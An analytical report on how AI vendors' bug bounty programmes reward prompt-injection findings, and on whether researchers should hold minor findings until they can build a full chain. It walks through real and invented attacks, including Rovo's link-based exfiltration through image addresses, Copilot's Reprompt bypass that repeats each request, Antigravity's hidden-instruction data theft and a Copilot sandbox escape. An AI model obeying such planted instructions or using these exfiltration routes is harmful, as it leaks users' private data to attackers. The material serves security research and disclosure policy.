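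Those are maximums, and the totals suggest that few people earned them through ordinary reports. Kotsovinos and Flynn report that Google had paid over $430,000 for AI-related issues by October 2025. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports that its first live hacking event devoted to AI, in Tokyo that April, produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards. If the $430,000 includes those rewards, most of it came from one invitation-only event.

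Google received more than 140 reports in the first year after it announced rewards for generative AI bugs, and about one in six led the product team to act on the problem, according to *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024). The rest could include duplicates and mistakes as well as partial findings, so the figure does not show how many accurate reports Google turned away.

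OpenAI's reward depends heavily on which programme takes the report. The Safety Bug Bounty opened with rewards of up to $7,500 for consistently reproducible, high-severity issues with clear recommended steps, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. In November 2026 OpenAI raised the rewards in its security programme. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that critical vulnerabilities in core products such as ChatGPT now earn a base bounty of up to $30,000. Exceptional critical findings can earn a base of up to $100,000, and bonuses can bring the total to $172,000.

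OpenAI may move a report between its safety and security bounty programmes. An agent hijacked by a web page fits the safety programme's description of indirect injection. If the attack also relies on a flaw that exposes other people's accounts, the researcher could argue that the report belongs in the security programme, where the reward could be several times larger.

OpenAI's security programme now also pays a multiplier for high-quality reports. According to Pogorelec, OpenAI values a reliable proof of concept because it isolates the bug, shows when someone can exploit it and demonstrates the impact. The new rates apply to reports that were still awaiting a bounty, and OpenAI will pay the difference on bounties it awarded in the 30 days before the announcement.

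Microsoft's lower rates for prompt injection are not typical of the industry. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounty programmes with public reward information for AI vulnerabilities. Twenty used the same scale for AI and traditional flaws, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most traditional ones of comparable severity, and four paid less. No programme's top reward for an AI flaw exceeded its top reward for a traditional one.

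### Working attacks that earn nothing

A researcher can prove serious harm and still receive no payment if the vendor already knows about the problem. Bounty programmes have long applied this rule to other software, and Google (2023) included it in its first criteria for AI reports. With prompt injection, however, the known problem can be as broad as "the agent may follow instructions on a web page", which covers many possible attacks.

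Google based Antigravity, its AI coding tool, on code licensed from Windsurf, the maker of a similar tool. In *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, Rehberger (2025) reports that Antigravity still had the vulnerabilities he had reported to Windsurf that May. His post describes five vulnerabilities, including ways to steal data and run commands on the user's computer through indirect injection.

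*Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, by the security company PromptArmor, describes an attack that begins when a programmer asks Antigravity to follow an online guide. Hidden instructions in the guide make the tool collect passwords and private code, then open a browser to send them out. This attack would rank high on any of the vendors' scales if judged by its result.

Google began listing such problems publicly about a week after researchers started reporting them. According to Willison (2025), the list included data theft and code execution by prompt injection through Antigravity's browser agent. Google classed both as "known issues", which made new reports ineligible for a reward, and said it was working on fixes. A forum thread on Brian Lovin's website quotes Google's admission that the agent was cautious with sensitive files but that there was "no enforcement".

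The exclusion did not cover every injection in Antigravity. Pillar Security, another security company, found one that got past Secure Mode, a setting for cautious users that restricts what the agent can do. The attack used a tool call that the restrictions did not apply to. CyberScoop reported that Pillar told Google about the flaw on 6 January 2026, and that Google patched it on 28 February and paid a bounty. Google could repair this specific safeguard without solving prompt injection in general.

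A researcher can check a public list before spending weeks on an attack that will earn nothing. Users can also learn from it about risks they might never hear of if Google closed each report privately. But they remain exposed until the fixes arrive, and the list gives researchers less reason to look for worse versions of the same attack.

Microsoft's exclusion is harder to check in advance. Its Copilot programme normally pays nothing for types of vulnerability for which Microsoft "is actively investigating broad mitigations", and a researcher outside the company may not know which types those are. Anthropic's policy gives clearer notice, at least for Claude Code's permission requests.

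Programmes also exclude some flaws that matter only in combination with others. Microsoft does not normally pay for an open redirect, which sends users from one of its web addresses to another site, unless the researcher combines it with another vulnerability to produce something more severe. Under these rules, an open redirect like the one in Claudy Day would normally earn nothing if a researcher reported it alone, but it could add to the value of a complete chain.

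A programme can also close a reporting route. In October 2026, Google temporarily stopped taking product vulnerability reports through its open-source bounty programme after a surge of automated submissions (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*).

### Rovo: a report that met the standard

Rovo is the AI assistant in Atlassian products, including Confluence, which is software for sharing documents at work. *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)*, by the bug hunter loacker, describes how a single link could make Rovo send company data to an attacker.

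The link opened Rovo with a prompt written into the web address. As soon as a logged-in user clicked it, Rovo treated the attacker's text as the user's own question and acted on it. The text disguised the leak as a request for help identifying a bird in a picture. It gave the address of an image on the attacker's server, containing a placeholder that Rovo had to replace with information about the user, such as an email address, before looking for the image. When Rovo requested the image, the information arrived in the attacker's server logs.

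A video with the report showed the same method taking a private API key, a kind of password for software, from a Confluence page. The attack also reached data in connected services, including Microsoft's SharePoint and Outlook. Atlassian rated the report P2, the second-highest of Bugcrowd's five priority levels, and paid $6,000.

The report identified a victim, the data that person could lose and the one action they had to take. It also gave Atlassian a link to test. If loacker had shown only that a link could start a chat with text the sender chose, the flaw would have been just as real, but Atlassian would have had to work out whether an attacker could use it to extract data. The published report does not show how Atlassian would have graded that smaller finding.

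Despite the high rating, Atlassian took just over eight months to mark the problem as resolved. The researcher reported the attack on 4 November 2025. Atlassian confirmed the severity and paid on 6 January 2026, then marked the problem as resolved on 8 July.

### One finding at three stages

An invented example makes the programmes easier to compare. Suppose a researcher finds that an AI email assistant follows instructions in a stranger's email, and develops the finding in three stages:

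1. **Changed output.** The email makes the assistant add a false sentence to the user's inbox summary.
2. **One-click data theft.** The email makes the assistant put a link in the summary. When the user clicks it, the text of another email goes to the attacker's server.
3. **Zero-click data theft.** The assistant summarises new mail automatically and loads an image whose address contains the other email's text. The user does nothing.

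The entries in the table are estimates based on the published rules and past cases. They assume that each vendor makes the assistant itself, that the product is in scope and that nobody has reported the problem before. The Microsoft entries use the consumer Copilot rates for inference manipulation, the Google entries assume a flagship product, and the OpenAI entries use the Safety Bug Bounty as it stood in March 2026.

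| Programme | Changed output | One-click data theft | Zero-click data theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Probably $0; at most $1,000 if Microsoft rates the impact as moderate | Important: $1,250 to $4,000 | Critical: $2,000 to $8,000 |
| Google | Probably out of scope | Up to $15,000, before any bonus | Up to $15,000, before any bonus |
| OpenAI | Out of scope without plausible, material harm | Up to $7,500 if it works at least half the time | Up to $7,500 if it works at least half the time |
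| Anthropic | Probably no bounty, because the impact is hard to demonstrate | Probably accepted | Probably accepted |

The estimates for Anthropic don't include amounts because they rest mainly on how the company handled earlier reports. It fixed a one-click flaw in Claude's desktop application that submitted prompts automatically, which resembles the second stage. Nothing in that case suggests that it would reject an attack that needed even less from the victim.

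The assistant obeys the stranger's email at all three stages, so the underlying weakness is the same. The reward rises because the researcher finds a way to get data out, and at Microsoft it rises again when the user no longer has to click. Google's published maximum is the same for both thefts, though its panel could still pay less for the second. The panel could also question whether a user who clicks a link has approved the leak. The researcher's best answer would be that the user agreed to open a page and did not know the link contained a private email.

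The first stage is harder to grade than it looks in the table, because a false sentence in the summary can do harm even when no data leaks. A user who is falsely told that a supplier has changed its bank account, for example, might pay an attacker. Microsoft could still treat this as influence over output, since the attacker has neither taken data nor used the victim's privileges. OpenAI might consider it plausible, material harm. A researcher who inserted a joke instead would show the same control over the summary but give both companies much less reason to pay.

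Reliability can also change the result. If the zero-click attack worked 40% of the time, it would fall below OpenAI's threshold, although an attacker could simply send more emails. Microsoft requires the vulnerability to be reproducible on the product's latest version but sets no percentage, so the same attack might still be rated critical there. If the vendor had already listed the attack as a known issue, as Google did with Antigravity, the researcher would probably receive nothing at any stage.

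## The vendors' case that injection without harm is not a vulnerability

A vendor that pays nothing for a report of a changed email summary usually accepts that the behaviour is real but disputes that a model following a stranger's text is a security flaw in itself. In a post about its defences against indirect injection, Microsoft (2025) argues that developers put text into a model's input because they want it to influence the output, and that in many cases this influence does the user no harm. Microsoft calls an injection a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as stolen data or an action the user did not intend. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, follows the same rule for its coding assistant, Copilot, and pays nothing for a report that shows only that untrusted content can influence or redirect the assistant's output.

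The vendors' position rests on four premises. Injection is a general weakness of current models that nobody can patch. An injection that affects only the attacker's own session harms nobody. The fault a developer can fix is usually elsewhere in the product. Paying for every altered output would reward endless variants of the same attack.

### A weakness that no patch removes

Programmers can usually fix an ordinary coding error by changing the faulty lines, but Microsoft describes indirect injection as an inherent risk of how language models work. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, a Pillar Security researcher who contributes to OWASP, made the same point at a conference in June 2026.

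If every product built on a language model has this weakness, a vendor learns nothing new from a report that its product has it. A bank would not pay to be told that its cashiers can be fooled, but it might well pay to learn that a fooled cashier can empty an account without a second signature.

Microsoft is reluctant to call a product faulty even after an injection has led to data theft. EchoLeak was a 2025 attack in which an email could make Copilot leak a user's data, and Microsoft fixed it under a CVE. But the company denied that the tools in such cases had failed in the usual sense, and said the lesson was that people could misuse AI in unforeseen ways.

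Later attacks support the claim that injection is hard to remove. En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026), a post by the researcher Håkon Måløy, describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot through Word. Hidden text in a document made Copilot alter a report and copy the hidden text into the finished file, which could then affect the next document. Måløy gave Microsoft 90 days before publishing and extended the period twice, to 144 days. *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft made two fixes, but neither closed the underlying flaw. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, December 2026) reports three more attack methods, collectively named ReLeak.

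Microsoft holds that a vendor can contain a weakness it cannot remove. It says it designs its products so that a successful injection should not harm customers, much as operating systems make memory errors difficult to exploit without eliminating every error. It distinguishes two kinds of defence. Probabilistic defences make an attack less likely to work. One of Microsoft's, called Spotlighting, can insert a special character between all the words of an outside document and tell the model not to obey any text marked that way. Deterministic defences guarantee that a particular attack will fail, for example by preventing the product from loading an image from an unknown server.

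Containment works only if the vendor knows where outside text enters the product and how data can leave. Suppose a researcher finds that an assistant obeys instructions in calendar invitations, which the vendor had assumed only colleagues could send. The vendor has learned of an entry point that its defences may not cover, even though the researcher has not stolen anything. The first premise is a good reason to reject a report whose only finding is that the model is open to injection, but a much weaker reason to reject one that identifies an entry point the vendor did not know about.

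Containment can also fail. Fogel said that lists of pre-approved commands had made some attacks easier, because the commands the attacker needed were already on them. In other cases an agent's own output had changed the limits of its sandbox.

### Effects on the attacker's own session

The second premise is most convincing for direct injection. A user who tricks an assistant into searching their own inbox sees only emails they could have opened anyway. As of March 2025, Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* excluded misleading or offensive content that people generated in their own sessions. They covered injections that a victim could not see and that changed the victim's account. They also covered injections into tools whose responses are used to make decisions that directly affect victims, even if no data leaked.

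A behaviour that affects only the attacker can become an attack on someone else once there is a way to deliver it. The security company Varonis demonstrated this with Reprompt, an attack on the consumer version of Copilot. HackingPassion's *Microsoft Patches Copilot Vulnerability That Leaked Data with One Click* (2026) reports that Copilot's safeguard against sending data to outside servers stopped only the first request. The researchers told Copilot to perform every action twice, and the second request went through.

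Someone who typed that prompt into their own Copilot would have leaked only their own data. But Copilot also accepted prompts in a link, so an attacker could run the same prompt in the session of anyone who clicked. The attacker's server then sent further instructions based on Copilot's answers. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the attacker could use these to ask where the user lived or which files they had opened that day. Varonis reported the attack in August 2025 and Microsoft patched it on 13 January 2026. A researcher who had found only the repetition trick would have had a partial finding that affected nobody else.

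Reprompt did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version, but Varonis later found an attack that did. That attack, SearchLeak, also started with a prompt in a link. Cloud Security Alliance describes it as a chain of three weaknesses, each enabling the next, that could let an attacker take emails and security codes after one click. CPO Magazine's *“SearchLeak” Copilot Vulnerability Chain* calls the three weaknesses "not all that concerning on their own", but Microsoft rated the chain critical and patched it.

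New features can make a previously harmless injection harmful. An assistant that follows hidden instructions but can only write on the user's screen has no obvious way to leak data. If the vendor later lets it send email, the same behaviour could expose the user's inbox. The vendor knows which features it plans to add, but an outside researcher usually doesn't. A triager's decision that a behaviour is harmless is therefore reliable only for the version they examined.

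Altered output can also do harm without any data leaving the product. Microsoft itself found more than 50 prompts from 31 companies hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. When a user clicked a button, the prompt tried to make the user's assistant remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft warned that such prompts could bias advice on health, finance and security. That warning is hard to reconcile with the view that influence over output is harmless until data leaks or the assistant takes an unauthorised action. However, these prompts try to change the assistant's memory and so affect later conversations, unlike a single odd summary.

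### Where the repairable fault lies

In November 2025, Thacker argued in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* that injection is usually only the means of delivering an attack, even though bug hunters like him could earn more bounties if it were treated as a vulnerability. He had previously treated injection as a flaw that developers could fix in its own right. He now estimates that in about 95% of cases the real vulnerability is what the application lets the model do after an injection, though this figure is a rough judgement, not a count.

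Thacker describes three attacks on an application that lets users chat with their email. In each, a stranger sends the user an email instructing the assistant to summarise the inbox, include a login code and get the result to the attacker. The attacks differ only in how the result reaches the attacker.

| Route out | How the summary reaches the attacker | Thacker's fix |
|---|---|---|
| Image | The victim's browser loads an image whose address contains the summary | Ask before loading outside content, or allow images only from trusted domains |
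| Email | The assistant sends the summary to the attacker | Make the user approve every outgoing message |
| Web request | The assistant opens an address that contains the summary | Remove web access, ask for approval, or open only addresses the user has supplied |

Fixing one route leaves the other two open. Yet Thacker says some programme managers treat several reports as duplicates because they all mention prompt injection. If that happened here, the vendor might pay for the first report, block images and leave the assistant able to email the inbox to a stranger. The researchers who reported the other two routes would receive nothing, even though they found different bugs. Thacker advises researchers to name the fault in the title, as in "Unauthorized Email Sending via AI Agent".

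The history of image leaks supports Thacker. Rehberger reported one to Microsoft in 2023, and Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* recounts that Microsoft was the first vendor to fix the problem. Fixes for Claude, Gemini, GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT followed. The vendors could fix how their products displayed images without first making the models immune to injection. Microsoft says it later blocked other routes, including some untrusted links.

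GitHub's rules apply this reasoning to its coding agent, which works on a repository (a project's store of code) and proposes changes for a person to review. A report is ineligible if it shows only that planted text steered the agent within its assigned repository. The researcher must show that the agent reached something outside that repository or that its changes got past a required review. GitHub writes, "Copilot proposes; you decide," and if a user accepts a harmful suggestion, it attributes the result to the user's decision.

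These rules give researchers a clear target, but they depend on the reviewer recognising a bad change. A programmer might easily miss one hostile line in a long and otherwise useful change. In Oasis's attack on Claude's desktop application, the request for permission appeared just when the user expected it. Fogel lists manual review among the defences that can fail when an agent is doing the work. A user's approval may be enough for GitHub to decide whether it owes a bounty, but it does not show that the user was safe.

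Thacker also allows for cases with no other fault to repair. For example, a company might use an AI tool to read its security logs and warn staff about attacks. An intruder who can write text into the logs could tell the tool to ignore the intrusion. The harm is a missing warning, so blocking images or restricting outgoing messages would not help. A person could check every decision, but then the company would have little use for the tool. Thacker says injection should probably count as a vulnerability in such cases. Måløy's Word attack is similar in that a reader who relies on altered figures can suffer a loss even though the document never leaves the company. Thacker's remaining 5% may grow as people let models make more decisions without checking them.

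### Endless variants and the cost of proof

Vendors rarely state the fourth premise, but their rules imply it. GitHub says it already knows that text in comments, issue descriptions and files can influence Copilot. An attacker can phrase the same instruction in countless ways.

Microsoft's public contest LLMail-Inject gives an idea of how many reports vendors could receive. More than 800 participants tested defences against injection, producing a dataset of over 370,000 prompts. If one prompt in a thousand had worked against a real product and earned $250, the smallest award in Microsoft's consumer Copilot programme, Microsoft would have paid about $92,500 for some 370 demonstrations. Many of them would probably have exposed the same weakness.

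A programme could avoid that expense without demanding a complete attack by paying once for each new entry point or exfiltration channel and treating other wordings as duplicates. This would fit Thacker's advice to sort reports by the fault that needs fixing. The number of possible prompts is a good argument against paying for each one, but not against recording or investigating a new route into the product.

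A rule based on harm also requires the outside researcher to prove the harm. Someone who has found that an assistant obeys planted text may spend weeks looking for a way to get data out. They earn nothing if they fail, and perhaps nothing if another researcher finds one first. The vendor's engineers can read the code and see which servers the product can contact, so they may be able to tell much faster whether data can get out.

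Vendors can argue that if they counted injection without harm as a vulnerability, they would have to investigate every incomplete report, including the many that lead nowhere. Their engineers could spend that time fixing attacks that already work. Which rule is better depends on how often partial findings lead to serious attacks and how easily a triager can pick out the promising ones.

### Russell's four reports on Copilot

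In early January 2026, the cybersecurity engineer John Russell publicly disputed Microsoft's decision to close four reports about Copilot. According to HackingPassion, Microsoft had told him the findings "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities". The security company TecnetOne describes the reports in more detail. Russell appears to have counted direct and indirect injection separately.

| Report | What Russell showed | Security boundary crossed |
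|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | A user could get Copilot to reveal its system prompt | None, under Microsoft's rules |
| Indirect injection | Instructions in material that Copilot read could also expose the system prompt | None shown, because the effect stayed within the user's session |
| File upload | A user could encode a forbidden file as plain text, upload it and have it rebuilt inside the session | Copilot's restriction on file types, but no barrier between users |
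| Running commands | A user could run commands in Copilot's isolated Linux environment | None shown, because the commands stayed inside the sandbox |

Microsoft replied that the behaviours crossed no defined security boundary and affected only the user's own session. Russell had not gained unauthorised access to data or extra privileges. Microsoft's published rules also do not treat extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability. According to TecnetOne, OWASP takes a similar view, and considers exposure of a system prompt dangerous if the prompt contains sensitive data or the product relies on it to enforce security. Neither TecnetOne nor HackingPassion mentions any secret in the prompt that Russell extracted.

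The file upload is harder to dismiss because Russell got around a restriction in Copilot. The bypass would weaken a security control if Microsoft blocked certain files because they could be used to attack the software that opens them. It would matter much less if Copilot simply did not support those formats. In its reported reply, Microsoft addressed the effect of the bypass but not the purpose of the restriction.

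Russell objected that Anthropic's Claude had refused the same inputs, so the behaviour could not be an unavoidable limitation of language models. This is a fair answer to the first premise, since it suggests Microsoft could have made Copilot more resistant. But neither account gives the number of times Russell tried each input, and Claude might have accepted a different wording, as it did in Claudy Day. The comparison also does not show whether Copilot's behaviour harmed anyone.

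Microsoft patched Reprompt about a week after Russell went public. That attack also relied on injection, but it sent a victim's data to someone else, so Microsoft followed its own rule in treating the two cases differently.

Later research makes the report about running commands look more important. Eye Security had explored Copilot's sandbox before Russell did, using commands in 2025 to list its running processes, network connections and file system. In 2026, researchers at Rubrik Zero Labs started with hidden text and found a way to make Copilot run code it normally refused, including commands that inspect the system. They then escaped from the sandbox to the machine hosting it and found a path to a victim's Microsoft 365 data. The flaw received a CVE and a severity score of 8.8 out of 10.

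Rubrik's work shows that the ability to run commands in Copilot's sandbox could become one step in a serious attack. It does not prove that Microsoft misapplied its rules to Russell, who had shown no way out of the sandbox. Rubrik may have tested a different version of Copilot, and it still had to find the escape. If it had stopped after getting Copilot to run the forbidden code, Microsoft could have closed its report for the same reasons it gave Russell.

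## The bug hunters' case for holding a minor finding until a chain is complete

Some bug hunters keep gadgets, behaviours that earn no bounty alone, in their notes instead of reporting them, because a gadget can become part of a report worth thousands of dollars. The practice comes from web security, and most published advice about it concerns ordinary web flaws rather than prompt injection.

### Saving gadgets for later

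The most direct advice to hold findings back comes from *How to find bugs on a hardened target using gadgets*, a guest article that Bugcrowd published in July 2025. It concerns well-secured products in which a hunter is unlikely to find one serious flaw. The author recommends noting every quirk, even if it is not a bug, such as a site that lets users change their email address without entering their password. The author also tells readers to save open redirects for a chain instead of reporting them by themselves.

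The main example is an imaginary website with two minor flaws. One is an open redirect, like the one in Claudy Day. The other is a path flaw in the user's dashboard. The dashboard fetches a profile from an address ending in a username, but does not check the username for "../", which means "go up one folder". A hunter can make the dashboard request a different page on the site, but knows of no page worth requesting. The article rates each flaw P4, Bugcrowd's second-lowest level. An attacker could combine them as follows:

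1. The attacker sends the victim a link to the victim's own dashboard, with a "username" that leads to the redirect.
2. The dashboard requests the redirect instead of a profile, and the redirect passes the request to the attacker's server.
3. The server returns a fake profile with code in the name field.
4. The dashboard displays the name without removing the code, so the victim's browser runs it as part of the site.
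5. The code changes the account's email address to the attacker's. The site should accept this change only from a submitted form, but it also accepts a simple page request.
6. The attacker requests a password reset and takes over the account.

The victim only had to click a link, and the article rates the result P1 or P2. However, steps 4 and 5 each depend on a weakness beyond the two original flaws. The example shows how gadgets fit together, but not how often a hunter finds all of them.

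The article also cites a case from 2025. An open redirect in Grafana, a program for displaying data, let attackers make the program load a plugin from their own server. The plugin's code then ran inside Grafana as if it were trusted.

### Advice to chain, and rules against waiting

Other platforms also encourage chaining. In Intigriti's *Chaining in action*, Alex Olsen, who leads the platform's hacker community, advises researchers to build a "mental library" of minor issues and try them in different combinations. In *A Step-by-Step Guide for Security Researchers to Maximize Payouts*, written for the platform Inspectiv, LachKov recommends chaining whenever possible and warns that reports without a clear harmful effect typically receive an informational rating and no bounty.

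A researcher can look for chains without holding findings for long, and several platforms forbid long delays. Intigriti's triage standards say researchers should never hoard vulnerabilities for more than 48 hours. HackerOne's *Detailed Platform Standards* tell researchers to disclose all vulnerabilities promptly, because stockpiling them to build chains "increases risk unacceptably". OpenAI's bounty rules also required prompt reporting in 2024.

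Bugcrowd's rules on reporting minor findings are mixed. Its *Code of Conduct*, updated four months after the guest article appeared, requires prompt reporting, and its *Standard Disclosure Terms* require researchers to disclose everything they learn about vulnerabilities in the systems they test. But the terms also "strongly suggest" not reporting certain minor issues, such as detailed error messages, unless the researcher can show a chained attack. Open redirects are not among those issues, so the guest article's advice to hold them seems to conflict with the terms.

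These rules apply to vulnerabilities, so a researcher who holds back an injection with no security impact could argue that, by Microsoft's own definition, they are not stockpiling vulnerabilities. That argument would be much weaker for an unreported exfiltration channel, which a vendor is more likely to recognise as a flaw.

### Pay and reputation

Hunters have good reason to expect little money for a partial finding. According to *Opt-In Program*, Bugcrowd automatically moves findings at its lowest level, P5, to "Informational" unless the customer asks to receive them. In *How to keep bug bounty findings alive in the queue* and a companion post, Yun (2026), a newcomer to HackerOne, describes submitting six reports in one day after about 12 hours of work. The programmes closed four as informative, one as a duplicate and one as not applicable, and Yun earned nothing. Yun maintains that every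 report described a real behaviour.

A complete chain can earn far more than a partial finding. SecurityWeek reported that in 2026 Google cut the base reward for a memory safety flaw in its Chrome browser to $500, though the amount rises if an attacker could more easily reach or exploit the flaw. A full chain could still earn up to $250,000. Google's rules for open-source software also let the reward panel pay less for a flaw that can be exploited only in combination with another that nobody has found.

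Bug hunters have this incentive because they are paid by result. A penetration tester has little reason to hold anything back, because a company pays the tester an agreed fee to examine its systems. In one tester's account, published by the security firm LevelBlue, the tester reports each low-severity finding and then combines them.

Hunters also worry that minor reports will damage their standing. Palant (2017), in *Observations on managed bug bounty programs*, complained that too many minor reports would lower his Bugcrowd rating and lose him invitations to private programmes, but Bugcrowd now counts informational reports as accepted.

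On HackerOne, the risk depends on how the report is labelled. HackerOne's *Signal & Impact* defines Signal as a researcher's average reputation per report, excluding informative reports. A researcher with four resolved reports worth 7 points each has a Signal of 7. An informative report leaves that unchanged, but a "not applicable" report scores −5 and lowers it to 4.6. According to HackerOne's *Reputation*, a high reputation brings private invitations, and a falling one limits how many reports a researcher can submit. Some programmes also set a minimum Signal. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, requires established researchers to have a Signal of at least 1.0 to report through HackerOne.

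Microsoft's rules give hunters more cause for concern. Reports closed as "Not a Security Vulnerability" or "Won't Fix" count as invalid in its accuracy score, so a researcher with three such closures out of ten reports scores 70. Microsoft also announced that from July 2026 its leaderboards would rank researchers by bounties instead of points, so an accurate report that earns no bounty would not improve a researcher's rank.

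### Whether an early report spoils the chain

A hunter who reports one link of a chain may lose it, because the vendor might fix it before the hunter finds the others. But under Bugcrowd's terms, the first person to report an unknown issue earns a reward if the report leads to a change in code or configuration, so a vendor that removes the link should normally pay something. If the vendor closes the report as informational and changes nothing, the hunter can still use the link. The hunter loses both the payment and the link only if the vendor fixes the behaviour without giving credit.

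Some links also survive a published attack, as the file uploads and the open redirect in Claudy Day did.

Several programmes say they will pay for a chain even if it includes a flaw they already know about. Under HackerOne's standards, programmes should judge such a report by its overall impact. In HackerOne's example, a researcher combines a new server flaw with an open redirect from an earlier report. The programme should pay for the new flaw at the severity it has in combination, and HackerOne says that "any top-tier program" will also reward the earlier report. But programmes can opt out of the standards, and HackerOne does not require the second payment.

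Intigriti pays according to the difference in impact. If researcher A receives $200 for an open redirect and researcher B then uses it in a $6,000 attack, B would receive roughly $5,800. A might regret having reported the redirect, but if A had held it, B could still have found it independently and received the whole $6,000, leaving A with nothing.

In *Duplicates*, an older, undated page, Google asks researchers to report bugs as early as possible, "even if they are not yet exploitable". Researchers could amend the report later and still receive the full bonus for a chain. This removes much of the reason to wait, provided the researcher finishes the chain before the vendor fixes the first bug.

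### Whether chains avoid duplicates and prove harm

The Bugcrowd guest article says that a chain is unlikely to be a duplicate, which is plausible because a rival would have to find every link. If a rival has an independent 30% chance of finding each of three links, they will find all three less than 3% of the time, but at least one about 66% of the time. If the rival reports that link and the vendor fixes it while the hunter is still working on the chain, the chain no longer works.

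Google says it has seen duplicates of every kind, including "really complex chains of bugs". If two chains have the same result and differ in only one link, Intigriti treats the second as a duplicate and tracks the different link as a separate issue. The second researcher could then get credit only for a minor flaw, despite having demonstrated a serious attack.

The number of rivals also seems to be growing. The software company Elastic received more than 1,390 reports through its HackerOne programme in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined, according to its *Agents vs. agents*. Elastic attributes the increase to language models, which make reports easy to produce, so many of the reports may contain nothing useful. Even useless reports can hurt a hunter who is holding a gadget. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Reports Disrupt Bug Bounty Programs* (2026) records that some organisations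 suspended their programmes because of them. By the time the hunter completes the chain, the programme may have stopped accepting reports.

The strongest reason to wait is that a complete chain shows the harm clearly. A triager who sees an attacker take over an account does not have to imagine what an open redirect might lead to. By default, Intigriti scores a report on the attack it demonstrates. But a programme's owner can score by type of vulnerability instead, which means ignoring any further steps in the demonstration, and Intigriti will not mediate if a researcher objects. A hunter who spends months on a chain for such a programme might be paid no more than for reporting the first link alone.

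### How long an AI gadget lasts

Bug hunters who work on AI products seem to have written little about how long they keep findings. Yun comes closest, describing a queue of eight findings that included a flaw in Claude Code. Yun had to wait because HackerOne limited how many reports newcomers could have open. Yun had expected to use the delay to stockpile good reports, but decided this was a mistake and that any finding worth submitting is "worth submitting now".

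Yun's reasons apply to most gadgets: the vendor may fix the flaw or document the behaviour as a known limitation, or another researcher may report it. While drafting a report on V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, Yun found that Google's developers had restored the fix the same day they removed it.

Yun recommends daily checks for Claude Code, which Anthropic updates every few days. But a flaw can survive frequent releases. Yun's notes include a piece of code that stayed the same from version 2.1.116 to 2.1.138. An ordinary software flaw like this lasts until somebody changes the code, whether or not the product uses AI.

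The wording of an injection can stop working when the vendor changes the model, even if the rest of the product stays the same. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports the results of replaying attacks from Microsoft's email contest on models the contest had not used. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-4o and 47% on GPT-5 mini, but only 22% on GPT-5 with high reasoning.

How well an injection works on other models also depends on which model the hunter found it on. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for injections found on DeepSeek-R1, which was easier to fool. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) found the same pattern in a public competition. The 44 attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded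 between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while attacks that worked on weak models succeeded mainly on other weak ones.

These studies compared different models and did not follow one product through an update. But an update usually brings a more resistant model, and attacks transfer least well from weaker models to more resistant ones. A saved injection that fools a weak model is therefore likely to stop working sooner than one that fools a strong model.

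An injection that has stopped working may be easy to replace. For *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers built an automated attacker that revised its prompts based on the responses it received, and ran more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that prevented every leak, across 15,000 attacks, was a filter in the application's own code that checked the model's answers before users saw them.

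AI gadgets therefore stop working at different rates. A particular injection wording probably stops working sooner than a typical web flaw, but a persistent hunter can often write another. An exfiltration channel is harder to replace and should last about as long as a web flaw in a product that changes equally often. The channel is usually the more valuable gadget to save, and also the one the vendor could most easily fix if it knew about it.

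Waiting can help because vendors often add new tools to AI products, and a new tool can supply the missing step in a chain. But waiting is also risky, because a vendor can rule out a bounty for a whole class of attack by listing it as a known issue, as Google did with data theft through Antigravity.

### A model of the hunter's choice

A simple model shows when waiting makes financial sense. It uses five quantities:

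- *v* is the reward for reporting the partial finding now.
- *V* is the reward for the complete chain.
- *p* is the chance that the hunter can complete the chain.
- *d* is the chance that the hunter loses the finding while holding it, for example because the vendor fixes it or somebody else reports it.
- *q* is the chance that the programme still pays *V* for the completed chain if the hunter reported the first link early.

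Assume that the hunter works equally hard on the chain either way. Holding is worth *pV*(1 − *d*) on average, because the hunter must complete the chain without losing the finding first. Reporting now is worth *v* + *pVq*: the immediate reward plus the chance of still being paid for the chain. Holding pays better when

*pV*(1 − *d* − *q*) > *v*.

If *V* = $6,000, the amount Atlassian paid for the Rovo attack, and *p* = 0.1, *d* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.2, the left side is 0.1 × $6,000 × 0.5 = $300. The hunter should therefore hold the finding if it would earn less than $300 now. These probabilities are illustrative, since nobody appears to have measured them. The table shows how other values of *v* and *q* change the choice.

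| Reward now (*v*) | Chance the chain still pays (*q*) | Average from holding | Average from reporting now | Better for the hunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.2 | $420 | $120 | Hold |
| $250 | 0.2 | $420 | $370 | Hold |
| $500 | 0.2 | $420 | $620 | Report |
| $0 | 0.8 | $420 | $480 | Report |

A programme can therefore encourage early reports without paying for every partial finding. Hunters have little to gain by waiting if they trust it to pay for a chain that includes a link they have already reported. HackerOne's standards and Google's older advice both suggest a *q* well above 0.2, at least when the vendor has not fixed the link. A hunter who has never seen a programme pay for such a chain might reasonably assume a lower figure.

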